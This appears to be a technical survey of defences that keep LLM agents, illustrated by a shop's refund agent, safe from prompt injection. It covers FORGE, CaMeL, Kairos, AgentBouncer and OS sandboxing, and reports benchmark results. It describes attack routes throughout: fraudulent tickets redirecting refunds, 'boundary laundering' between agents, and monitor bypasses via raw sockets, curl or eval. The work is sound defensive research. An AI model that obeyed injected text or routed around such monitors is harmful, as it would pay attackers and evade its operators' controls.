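The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so FORGE denies action `a` if it is a refund and it is tainted. Two more rules define taint:

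```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Taint therefore passes along a chain of any length. The 950-euro refund depends on the ticket, so FORGE would deny it, but it would also deny every legitimate refund, because they all begin with a customer's ticket.

Palumbo and colleagues have a finer policy that looks at where individual values came from. Adapted to refunds, its central rule is:

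```
Deny(a) :- IsRefund(a), Tainted(a), DestValue(a, v), not Anchored(v).
```

Here `v` is the account that would receive the money, and "anchored" means it comes from a source the policy trusts. A tainted refund can now go ahead if the account is anchored. A companion rule denies the action if the account is missing, because the main rule would then have nothing to match. The shop's earlier rule had a similar gap, which let a renamed argument through.

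In the original policy, a value counts as anchored if it appears in the user's request or in records the operator maintains. That suits a personal assistant, whose user is trustworthy even when incoming email is not. But the support agent's user may be the attacker, and the ticket would then anchor the stranger's account simply by naming it. The shop should accept only the account stored with the order. In a similar policy for a simulated retailer, Palumbo and colleagues permit refunds only to the order's original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile.

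FORGE's event graph also records earlier calls, which helps with the five refunds of 190 euros. In a case study on a coding agent, one rule adds up the sizes of all edits that a security scanner hasn't yet checked, and blocks further edits once the total passes 1,000 lines. A similar rule could add up refunds. It would cover only one session's graph, so a customer who opened five separate conversations could still collect 950 euros unless the policy also used the shop's database.

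### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Palumbo and colleagues used a GPT-4o agent to test FORGE against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while hostile instructions arrive in its tool results. They ran each configuration five times, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs each time. All the configurations reported below repeat the user's original request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

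| Defence added to the repeated request | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE with context-wide rule | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

The context-wide rule comes from an earlier system called FIDES and resembles the first refund rule above. It refuses any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context, and the agent completes only a third of its tasks. With the provenance rules, the agent completes nearly twice as many tasks and has about the same protection, but it still completes a quarter fewer than with the repeated request alone.

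The tool filter works better than its simplicity suggests. A language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use. This prevents most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, while reducing the number of completed tasks by about half as much. But it would do little to protect the refund agent, because the fraudulent ticket uses the same tool as an honest one and the filter would have to leave `issue_refund` available.

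The 0.9% figure, which is 43 attacked runs out of 4,745, slightly understates how well FORGE did. In 33 of those runs, FORGE blocked the harmful calls, but the benchmark counted the attempt as a success. In the other ten, the attack only aimed to get a certain hotel recommended in the agent's final answer, which involves no tool call for FORGE to check.

FORGE let some harmful calls through when the agent ran without the repeated request. In three runs, it allowed a booking at the attacker's chosen hotel. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, and no rule compared the booking with the user's limits on price and rating. AgentDojo's attack text followed a fixed pattern that nobody had adapted to FORGE. An attacker who knew the policy would look for gaps like this one, so the low success rate is weak evidence that FORGE would stop a determined attacker. GPT-4o is also an old model,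 and the 14.1% baseline may not hold for current ones.

FORGE's provenance rules raised the median run time by about 6% but the mean by 30%. A minority of much longer runs would explain the difference. Palumbo and colleagues found that agents make further model calls after a refusal, which takes extra time.

### Mistakes without an attacker

A second benchmark, tau2-Bench, concerns mistakes rather than attacks. An agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a retailer under long written rules about cancellations, payments and refunds. Palumbo and colleagues translated these rules into Datalog and tested three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) with and without FORGE, in 1,968 trials per condition. The agents' prompts included the written rules in both conditions.

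With FORGE, the average success rate on the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained the most, going from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell by 1.5 points. On the retail tasks, the average rose from 86.3% to 87.4%, which could be chance. FORGE blocked 153 calls in the retail trials, 24 of them concerning where a refund should go. Agents still completed the task in 108 of the 131 retail trials with a blocked call, because FORGE returns a reason with each refusal and the agent can try something else.

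With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured in the agent's code. Mean task time rose by less than 7%, and the cost of model calls rose by less than 4%.

The best evidence for wrapping the HTTP libraries comes from a smaller test. In MALADE, a five-agent system that studies drug side effects, one agent requests drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over the web. The policy required a supervisor's approval before each session's requests. The agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and they reached the correct answer in all 15 trials either way. Average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE, mostly because agents had to get approval and try again. But these agents had only skipped a step, and Palumbo and colleagues report no test in which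 a tool tries to reach the network by a route that FORGE doesn't wrap.

A shop whose refund policy exists only in English could have a language model translate it into Datalog. In ten attempts with the airline's rules, three translations matched the handwritten policy on three tasks kept aside for testing. Most of the failures in the main set of five came from translations that blocked a legitimate cancellation. The translator had checked its rules against recorded conversations, but these contained no legitimate cancellations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed.

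### Which routes the weaving closes

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies never runs, provided two conditions hold. Complete mediation requires the monitor to check every action the policy concerns. Faithful observation requires the facts FORGE gives the policy to be accurate, including the arrows in the graph. The guarantee does not cover policies permitting actions that could tamper with the monitor or the state of the process.

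Faithful observation can fail even when FORGE intercepts the refund. For example, the model might read the fraudulent ticket and write "950" into a "refund due" field, which a nightly job then pays. Unless the shop records the link between the field entry and the payment, the graph has no arrow from the ticket to the payment, and the refund looks untainted. A tool that starts several tasks at once can cause a similar gap if the tasks exchange messages that FORGE hasn't recorded yet.

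Complete mediation depends on how a call reaches the payment service. If the model proposes the call, the dispatch wrapper is enough, provided FORGE supports the framework. LlamaIndex, CrewAI and the Claude Agent SDK are not on FORGE's list of supported frameworks, so each would need its own wrapper.

When other code calls `issue_refund` directly, the call skips the dispatch wrapper but still goes through the HTTP check if the function uses `httpx` or `requests`. The policy then needs a rule that can find the amount and the recipient in the payment service's format. It also has to handle requests that no model message led to. The MALADE policy permits some of these under a separate rule, but a shop that wrote a similar rule too broadly would approve every payment its nightly job made.

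Code that takes the payment key and sends its own request goes through the same HTTP check if it uses one of the two wrapped libraries. FORGE doesn't cover code that opens a raw network socket, uses a different HTTP library, or starts a separate program such as `curl`. Anyone can add a wrapper for a missing library, but they have to know the application uses it, and any update to a dependency could introduce another. SASI avoided this problem by starting with a check on every instruction in the program and removing those it could prove unnecessary. Each new wrapper also adds code that has to be trusted. Sridhar and Hamlen (2011), in *Flexible In-lined Reference Monitor Certification*, warn that the trusted computing base of a monitor built with aspect-oriented programming can quickly grow large.

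The calculator that passes the model's text to `eval` remains a problem because an attacker can choose the expression it runs. FORGE would catch an expression that sends a refund through `requests`, but the attacker can avoid this check by opening a socket instead. Python also lacks the restrictions that kept Java programs from interfering with SASI's checks.

The shop's settings determine how much of this protection it gets. SASY Labs' *Quick Start* describes a single call, `sasy.instrument()`, as wrapping both HTTP requests and agent tool calls. In the October 2026 release of the Python client, however, SASY Labs leaves HTTP checks off by default. A shop that accepts the default has a check only at the dispatch point. The client also skips any framework it can't instrument, with only a warning, unless the developer has marked that framework as required. Before going live, the shop could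 repeat the mock-payment test with a forbidden refund sent through `requests` from a function that no framework dispatches. If the mock records a payment, the HTTP check is missing or the policy has no rule for the request.

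## The view that a restricted language can confine tools inside one process

FORGE's designers had to find the ways out of a Python process and put a check on each one. Other researchers start with code that has no way out of the process and give it only the access its job requires. If a program can't reach a file, a network connection or a secret unless someone passes it in, the interpreter or compiler serves as the boundary, and everything can run in one process. Supporters of this view agree that `issue_refund` should never touch the payment key, but they deny that keeping the two apart requires a second process.

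### A refund object in place of the payment key

The payment key gives all the code in the shop's application the same ambient authority. The alternative is a capability, a reference to a thing that also serves as permission to use it. Code that holds the reference can use the thing, and code without the reference has no way to get at it. With capabilities, the refund would go like this:

1. Trusted set-up code, which holds the payment key, looks up the logged-in customer's order.

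2. It creates a refund object for that order. The key, the account on file and the 200-euro limit are inside the object, and its only method is `pay(amount)`.

3. It passes the object to `issue_refund`, which receives nothing else.

4. The model proposes sending 950 euros to the stranger's account. The tool calls `pay(950)`, and the object refuses. The tool has nowhere to put the stranger's account, because `pay` takes no such argument.

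If the object also keeps a running total, it stops the five refunds of 190 euros, at least within one conversation. The limit applies no matter which code calls `pay`, and `close_complaint` can make refunds only if someone gives it the object too. A malicious library would find no key to steal. The confused deputy problem largely disappears, because the same object carries both the authority to pay and the account to be paid, and nothing in the ticket can separate them.

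This works only if the language keeps code from reading an object's private contents, finding powerful functions by name, and reaching into memory directly. Python prevents none of these. A programmer could easily write the refund object in Python, but any code that held it could read the key from its attributes, and code that didn't hold it could import an HTTP library and search for the key. The object would still prevent mistakes, but it would not confine hostile code.

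### CaMeL's interpreter for the model's plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses a restricted language to confine the model's plan, the part of the system that an attacker can most easily influence (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

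CaMeL builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement, a privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL's interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

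Since the shop's user may be the attacker, the trusted request would have to come from the shop itself, for example "process ticket 4711 under the refund policy", and the ticket would have to arrive as a tool result. The plan might then be:

```
ticket = read_ticket("4711")
claim  = query_ai_assistant(f"Find the order and amount: {ticket}", Claim)
order  = get_order(claim.order_id)
issue_refund(order.id, order.account, claim.amount)
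```

The privileged model writes these four lines before any model has read the ticket. The interpreter stores the ticket in a variable and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns an order number and the amount, 950. The fraudulent paragraph can influence those two values, but it can't add a fifth line to the plan. The plan doesn't use the stranger's account, because it takes the account from the order.

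The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they describe a value and don't grant power as the refund object does. Before `issue_refund` runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The shop's policy would refuse the 950 euros because of the limit. If the privileged model had written a careless plan that took the account from the ticket, the account's label would list the ticket as a source, and the policy could refuse that too.

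CaMeL can trace values more precisely than FORGE, which has to assume that a model's reply depends on everything the model has read. CaMeL's interpreter carries out each assignment itself, so it records that `order.account` came from `get_order`. The account still depends on the ticket through the order number. A policy that rejected every such dependence would block legitimate refunds, so the shop would have to accept accounts from its order database and separately check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.

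A CaMeL policy examines one call at a time, which is awkward for rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before it runs. Their system translates it into a finite-state machine, a map of the points that the program can reach and the steps between them, and a program called a model checker tests every path through the map. One of their rules for payments is:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\texttt{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\texttt{recipient\_tainted} \lor \texttt{amount\_tainted}))$$

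**AG** means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. The map also records which tools a path has already called, so a shop could forbid a second refund. A plan that issued refunds in a loop would then fail before the first payment. The model checker doesn't track how many times a loop runs, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. It also can't compare 950 with 200, because the amount doesn't exist until the quarantined model has read the ticket, so that comparison still needs CaMeL's check at the call.

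*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as much more secure than tool filtering, or than marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request, on AgentDojo, the benchmark that FORGE's designers also used. It describes the reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest. The paper also identifies a gap in CaMeL's protection.

### A gap between two confined agents

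The gap appears when one agent calls another as a tool, which in many frameworks is an ordinary function call inside the process. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

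The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, which treated that sentence as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They conclude that, under mild assumptions, it affects any system of this kind that has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data.

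The refund agent would have the same problem if a separate triage agent summarised the tickets and passed it the summaries. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies on tool calls, and some policies would help here. A 200-euro limit would still hold, because it compares numbers. A rule that accepted any account from a trusted source would fail, because the stranger's account would now carry the label of the user's own request.

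Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for values derived from untrusted data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never reads. On MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The step from 0.2% to zero matters more than its size suggests, because the average depends on which attacks the benchmark includes, and the Slack example is a working attack on the gap that multi-CaMeL closes. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest models.

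### Confining the tools themselves

CaMeL confines the model's plan, but the tools are still ordinary Python functions. When the interpreter calls `issue_refund`, the function runs with all the authority of the process. A nightly job can still call it directly, and a library can still take the payment key. The calculator tool is particularly dangerous because the interpreter would check the call, but ordinary Python would then evaluate the expression outside the interpreter's control. A shop that used CaMeL would have to remove the calculator or never pass it text from a ticket.

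WebAssembly can confine a tool's own code. It is an instruction format that compilers can produce from languages such as C and Rust. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. To do such things, it has to call functions supplied by the host, the program that loads the module. The shop could compile its refund tool into a module and supply a single function, `pay(amount)`, tied to one order. The payment key would stay in the host's memory, which the module can't address. The function would serve the same purpose as the refund object, and the tool couldn't reach the key by inspecting the function.

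The WebAssembly runtime confines everything inside the module, including any libraries compiled into it, but it does not confine the host's functions. A carelessly designed host function can therefore defeat the confinement. If the shop supplied a general `http_request` function that attached the payment key to every request, the module could pay anyone. The runtime is also part of the trusted computing base.

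Python tools are harder to move because they need a Python interpreter that runs as WebAssembly. Version 1.25.0 of smolagents, Hugging Face's framework for agents that write their actions as Python code, offered one. According to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, it combined Pyodide, a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, with a separate program called Deno. So the only agent framework here that adopted WebAssembly also used a second process, and it used both for code the model wrote, not for the developer's tools. The documentation for version 1.26.0 no longer lists this option.

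Hardened JavaScript applies the capability idea to a language that many developers already use. In ordinary JavaScript, as in Python, code can find powerful functions by name. It can also alter built-in objects that the whole program shares, so a malicious library could replace a standard function and read whatever other code passes to it. Hardened JavaScript first freezes those shared objects. The developer then loads a tool into a compartment, which has its own global names, limited to those the developer put there. A refund tool without `fetch`, JavaScript's usual function for web requests, can't contact the payment service, but it can call `pay` if the developer provides that function. JavaScript also lets a function use a variable that no outside code can read, so the refund object can keep the key there.

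A compartment confines only the code loaded into it. The framework, the set-up code and any library outside the compartment keep their full authority. A compartment also does not limit processor time, so a tool stuck in an endless loop could freeze the whole agent.

### Letting a compiler refuse the program

Two recent proposals use a compiler to check generated code before it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the developer writes an environment that lists the capabilities an agent may use, and the compiler tracks in the program's types which capabilities each piece of code uses. The classical capability model bans powerful objects that any code can reach by name, but this proposal can allow them because every use appears in the types. The environment also offers a function that sends questions to a second model. The type system ensures that no capability passes through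 this function, so text that misleads the second model can't trigger an effect.

*LACUNA* (2026) treats the agent's task as a hole in a program, which the model fills with code. The names in scope at the hole are the agent's permissions. If the shop put a hole where only `refund` and `amount` were in scope, code that tried to open a network connection would not compile. The design also controls where data can go. In one example, a user wants to analyse a confidential contract with an agent whose model runs on someone else's servers. The model may write the analysis code, but the compiler requires it to be a pure function, one that holds no capabilities. The function can read the contract but cannot send the text back to the model.

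LACUNA goes further than CaMeL in that the compiler enforces the same rules on the rest of the program as on the generated code. It also assumes that the model may deliberately write harmful code. Of these designs, it comes closest to confining the shop's ordinary tools along with the model's output. But a shop with a working LangChain agent would have to rewrite those tools in a language with the right type system, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* acknowledges that its approach needs a tailored environment for each agent. Part of that environment can be reused, which mainly reduces the work for agents after the first.

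### Java gives up its Security Manager

Java's Security Manager was a decades-long attempt to restrict code inside a process. In the first release, it kept applets, small Java programs downloaded by web browsers, away from the user's files and network. From version 1.2, it treated all code as untrusted by default, and a policy had to grant each program its permissions. The maintainers deprecated it in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in 2025.

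OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) proposed deprecating Java's Security Manager for several reasons. The proposal calls the permission model brittle. A developer who only wanted to restrict which files a program could read also had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. To approve an operation, the Security Manager checked all the code that had led up to it, the same rule that Erlingsson and Schneider had enforced with inlined monitors. An application therefore needed the permissions of every library it called, even for operations it never performed itself. Many developers just granted every permission. The checks were also slow enough that Java left the Security Manager off by default.

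Java's Security Manager took considerable work to maintain. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley (2024) counted over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries that had to check permissions, and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges to work under it. The maintainers had to review every change to these methods. Removing the Security Manager would delete more than 50,000 lines of code, including tests. For sandboxing, Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, hypervisors and operating-system controls.

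These complaints are mostly about burden and neglect, so they don't prove that language-level confinement is impossible, but they matter to a shop deciding what its developers will put up with. Mullan and Buckley also argue that most current threats involve malicious data, which the Security Manager was poorly equipped to stop. This objection applies directly to the refund, because a permission to connect to the payment service would allow the 950-euro refund as well as an honest one of 190 euros.

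### Python's hooks and a Python interpreter

Python's audit hooks, proposed in *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), look like a ready-made monitor. They are functions that the runtime calls when a program does something notable, such as importing a module, compiling text into code or connecting to a network address. A hook can stop the operation by raising an error, and code can't remove a hook through the normal interface. A hook on network connections would cover raw sockets opened from Python and HTTP libraries that FORGE doesn't wrap.

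Dower nevertheless states that the feature "is not sandboxing". Every past attempt to sandbox the standard Python interpreter had failed. Dower's explanation is that a sandbox has to deny hostile code certain functions that Python itself needs. For example, Python has to be able to compile text into code to import a module from source, and if that ability remains, hostile code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

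Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* later added a blunter warning to the documentation that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks installed from Python. Developers must at least install security-sensitive hooks through the C interface before the runtime starts, and should remove modules that can alter memory. Even a hook that was not disabled or bypassed would receive only the payment service's address, because the amount and the account travel inside the encrypted connection.

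smolagents comes closer to what this view asks for, because Hugging Face wrote a new interpreter for the model's code. It runs inside the agent process. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, it works through the program one operation at a time, and any operation that its developers haven't defined raises an error. Imports fail unless the developer has authorised them, and a cap on the number of operations stops endless loops.

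Hugging Face has changed how it describes this interpreter. An early tutorial warned that no local Python sandbox could be completely secure. The reference page for version 1.25.0 called the interpreter suitable for running untrusted code. The page for version 1.26.0 states that it "is not a security sandbox" and directs developers to remote execution.

The published flaws support the later wording. *CVE-2025-5120*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), records a sandbox escape in version 1.14.0 that let attackers run arbitrary code. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) records a second escape, caused by incomplete validation. In 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-4963* reported code injection through an incomplete fix for the second. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* also lists a request-forgery flaw in the same interpreter, where an attacker makes someone else's program send web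 requests. According to OSV, the second escape requires a prompt injection that makes the agent write malicious code. An attacker who controls only the text of a ticket could attempt this.

### Whether these failures count against capabilities

Supporters of capabilities can reply that Java and Python were the wrong languages to start from. Both let code find files and network connections by name, so their designers had to check or remove each dangerous operation. Someone could forget a check in any of Java's 1,000 methods. In a capability language, forgetting to grant a capability only leaves a tool unable to do its job, which its developer will notice.

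The reply works well for the Security Manager and for audit hooks. It works less well for smolagents, whose interpreter also starts by refusing anything that hasn't been explicitly defined. The programs it runs still handle ordinary Python objects, and they can regain the ambient authority of the original interpreter if those objects lead back to it. Hugging Face warns in its tutorial that a harmless-looking module can contain a reference to a dangerous one.

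CaMeL also interprets restricted Python, but it differs from smolagents mainly in who can influence the program. In smolagents, the model that reads a hostile web page or ticket may also write the next piece of code, so the interpreter has to confine code that an attacker helped write. CaMeL's planning model never reads that text, so the interpreter normally runs code that is at worst mistaken. If boundary laundering carries the attacker's text to a privileged model, however, CaMeL's interpreter has to confine a hostile program, which smolagents' interpreter failed to do.

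A shop that keeps model-written code in its process can at least restrict what that code can use. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI agents*, a security consultancy's advice on smolagents, recommends against authorising extra imports. It advises limiting the generated code to logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to tools, and having developers write a narrow tool for each outside service. The refund agent would then have a tool that can pay only the account on the order, instead of permission to import `requests`.

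## The view that the operating system should watch the whole process

Mullan and Buckley pointed Java developers who still needed a sandbox to the operating system. A program can calculate and change its own memory without help, but to use a disk or a network card it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. A monitor in the kernel can therefore check everything an agent process does to the outside world.

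All four routes to the payment service end in the same few system calls, whether the code uses `requests`, a raw socket or `curl`. FORGE needs a separate wrapper for each of these, but the kernel doesn't, because none of them can send a packet without it.

Code in the process can't rewrite the monitor either. It can replace a Python hook with a single assignment, but it can't write to the kernel's memory. There is therefore a strong case that a monitor in the kernel meets two of Anderson's requirements. The case is weaker for the third, that the monitor be small enough to verify, because Linux is far larger than the operating system that Anderson's panel thought too big. Supporters can reply that a check inside the process depends on the same kernel, so the kernel is already in the trusted computing base.

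### What Linux offers

A seccomp filter is a small program that a process gives to the kernel, which runs it on each system call the process makes. The filter receives a number identifying the operation and the call's direct arguments. It returns a result such as "allow", "fail with an error" or "kill the process". Child processes inherit the filter. A support agent seldom needs to start other programs, so the shop could use a filter to forbid that, which would prevent the agent from running `curl`.

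The filter is less useful for controlling the refund itself. To open a connection, a program writes the destination's address in memory and gives the kernel a pointer to that location. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, filters cannot follow pointers, so the shop's filter could forbid all connections but couldn't allow the payment service while refusing an attacker's server. The restriction is deliberate, because a process might change the memory after the filter had read it. The documentation also says that filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build one.

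Landlock's rules control access to resources such as files and network ports. As Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026), any process can use it to give up access it doesn't need, without administrator rights, and can never take that access back. The shop could let the agent read its own code, write no files, and connect only to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. But Landlock's network rules specify a port without a host, so a rule that lets the agent reach the payment service and the model provider on port 443 also lets it reach an attacker's website on that port.

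eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that run when a chosen event occurs, such as the opening of a file. Depending on where the administrator attaches it, an eBPF program can record the event or refuse it. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe one use of it with agents, a tool called AgentSight that traces system calls and encrypted traffic so that a second model can compare them. AgentSight detects suspicious behaviour but doesn't block it. It can read encrypted traffic only by hooking into a particular encryption library.

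System-call notification is the most flexible of these mechanisms, because it hands the decision to an ordinary program. For a connection, it works like this:

1. A tool asks to connect to some address. A seccomp filter marks the call for notification.

2. The kernel suspends the thread that made the call and notifies a supervisor, which is a separate process. (A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a process can run at once.)

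3. The supervisor reads the address from the tool's memory and applies whatever policy it has. It could even consult a language model.

4. The supervisor returns an error to the tool, or tells the kernel to carry on with the call.

The supervisor's check is unsafe when it lets the kernel carry on with the original call. While one thread waits for approval, another thread in the same process can overwrite the address in memory. The supervisor can therefore approve the model provider's address and the kernel can then connect to a different one. For this reason, the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* states that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". For some operations, the supervisor can avoid the race by doing the work itself from its own copy of the arguments. For example, it can open a file and install the open file in the tool's process. Each operation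 handled this way needs its own supervisor code.

### Why the kernel can't give two tools different rights

The race is possible because the threads of a process share memory. For the same reason, the kernel can't reliably separate two tools that run in one process.

The kernel can identify the thread that requested a connection, but not the Python function. The shop could try running each tool in its own thread. Landlock rules bind the thread that adopts them and anything that thread starts later, but not its sibling threads unless the developer sets a flag that extends the rules to the whole process. The calculator could therefore run in a thread that has given up network access, while `issue_refund` runs in one that has kept it. A hostile expression in the calculator could no longer open a connection.

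The calculator's thread wouldn't need to open a network connection itself. It shares memory with the refund tool's thread, so it can read the payment key, change the amount of a refund about to go out, add another refund to the queue, or replace the function that the other thread will run next. The refund tool's thread then sends the money, and the kernel allows it because that thread may use the network. If the refund tool keeps a connection to the payment service open, the calculator's thread could also write to that connection, since threads normally share open connections and the Landlock rule restricts only making new ones.

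Running both tools in one thread and changing its rights before each call doesn't work either, because once the thread drops network access for the calculator, it can't regain that access for the next refund.

Landlock prevents this kind of interference between processes. As Salaün explains, a restricted process can't use Linux's debugging interface on a process that has rights it lacks. But two threads in the same process can change each other's data without it, so there is no request for Landlock to refuse.

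The agent process therefore has every right that any of its tools needs. The calculator can reach the payment service because the refund tool needs to reach it. The shop could give the calculator separate rights by running it as a separate program, started without the key and under its own rules, but then it would no longer be an in-process tool.

Rules for the whole process are still useful because they can stop the agent from writing files or starting programs, and can force its traffic through an external gate. Two research systems from 2026 combine such rules with a monitor that allows or blocks each effect individually.

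### Kairos holds an effect before deciding on it

Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, runs the whole agent in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. The framework, the tools and any programs they start all run inside it, while the monitor runs on the host machine. The agent has three channels to the outside: files in its working directory, network traffic, and the terminal that carries the user's task. A firewall rule sends all network traffic to a proxy, which decrypts it. A refund from `issue_refund` and one from the calculator would reach the proxy as the same kind of web request.

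The monitor's decision on an effect $e$ depends on $\sigma$, the record of everything that has crossed the boundary so far:

$$\delta(\sigma, e) = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & \text{if a rule forbids } e \\ \text{release} & \text{if the policy vouches for } e \\ \text{defer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy approves an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient, come from sources the operator has declared trusted, and any sensitive data it carries is cleared for the destination. Kairos can't follow a value through the model, so it keeps a list of the values the agent has received from trusted sources and checks the effect's controlling values against it, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

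For the refund, the shop would declare its order database a trusted source. The account on the order would then match, but the stranger's account would not because it came from the ticket, so Kairos would hold the request and give the agent a placeholder reply. Neither condition concerns the size of a payment, so the 200-euro limit would need a separate rule.

A decision oracle then decides whether to allow the held request. The tests used a second language model as the oracle, though a person could fill the role. The oracle receives the task, the record of events and the origin of each value. It can allow only requests that the policy deferred, so even if the ticket corrupts the model's decision, that decision can't override a written rule. If the oracle fails to answer, Kairos refuses the request.

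Holding an effect is most useful when later events reveal its purpose. For example, a coding agent follows an online guide and installs a script that runs whenever it commits code. Many projects have such scripts, so Kairos keeps this one in a staging copy of the files. When the agent commits, the script tries to send a private key to an outsider, and the policy blocks it. The oracle now has good reason to discard the script too. A fraudulent refund may leave no such evidence, and Kairos can't wait long for any, because it must decide when the agent makes its next state-changing web request.

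Hempel and colleagues tested these decisions on three benchmarks, but without the virtual machine. The benchmarks' tools are simulated objects in memory that produce no real file or network traffic, so they had to attach Kairos to the code that runs each tool call. The results therefore measure Kairos's policy and oracle at what amounts to a dispatch point. Each cell gives the figure without a defence, then with Kairos.

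| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, then 2.7% | 82.7%, then 85.1% | 59.8%, then 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%, then 1.7% | 53.3%, then 51.7% | 55.5%, then 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4%, then 8.8% | 66.7%, then 65.3% | Not reported |

AgentDyn's tasks are open-ended, and agents did worse on them under attack because later steps often depended on something Kairos was holding. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once and took the results without a defence for these two benchmarks from earlier publications, so small differences are weak evidence.

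When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything it would have deferred, the AgentDojo agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks when not under attack, with no measurable gain in security. CaMeL let through fewer attacks (0.2%) but completed 38.0% of the tasks. That is a much larger drop in task completion than Peters-Gill and colleagues describe for CaMeL, perhaps because they ran it without its tool policies, while Hempel and colleagues turned those policies on.

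The shop should pay most attention to the AutoDojo attacks that got through. They targeted tasks such as "Process this ticket", in which the user delegates authority to a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. AutoDojo's attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. An attacker who knew how the oracle works could probably do better.

The speed measurements do come from the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each web request. On AgentDojo, the oracle increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% under attack.

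### AgentBouncer checks what a tool does as it runs

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a monitor for coding agents that works at the level of system calls. One of its test attacks uses a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a code change as advertised but also deletes a file of group passwords. The proposed call looks harmless, so a check at the dispatch point has no basis for refusing it. AgentBouncer blocks the deletion with a permission error, and the agent still finishes its task.

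AgentBouncer does this through system-call notification. While a tool runs, the kernel pauses its requests about files, programs, processes and connections, and passes them to AgentBouncer. AgentBouncer looks first for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a preset profile of 60 permissions, such as reading shared libraries, and then for an earlier permission that covers the whole directory. If it finds none, it sends the request to an arbiter, a language model that judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and safe. Tools can connect only to their own machine or to a proxy that decrypts web requests, and those requests go through the same checks.

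The shortcuts make this practical. Runs without an attack averaged 28,167 decisions, of which the arbiter made 7.8. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every request to the arbiter would take 25.5 hours per task.

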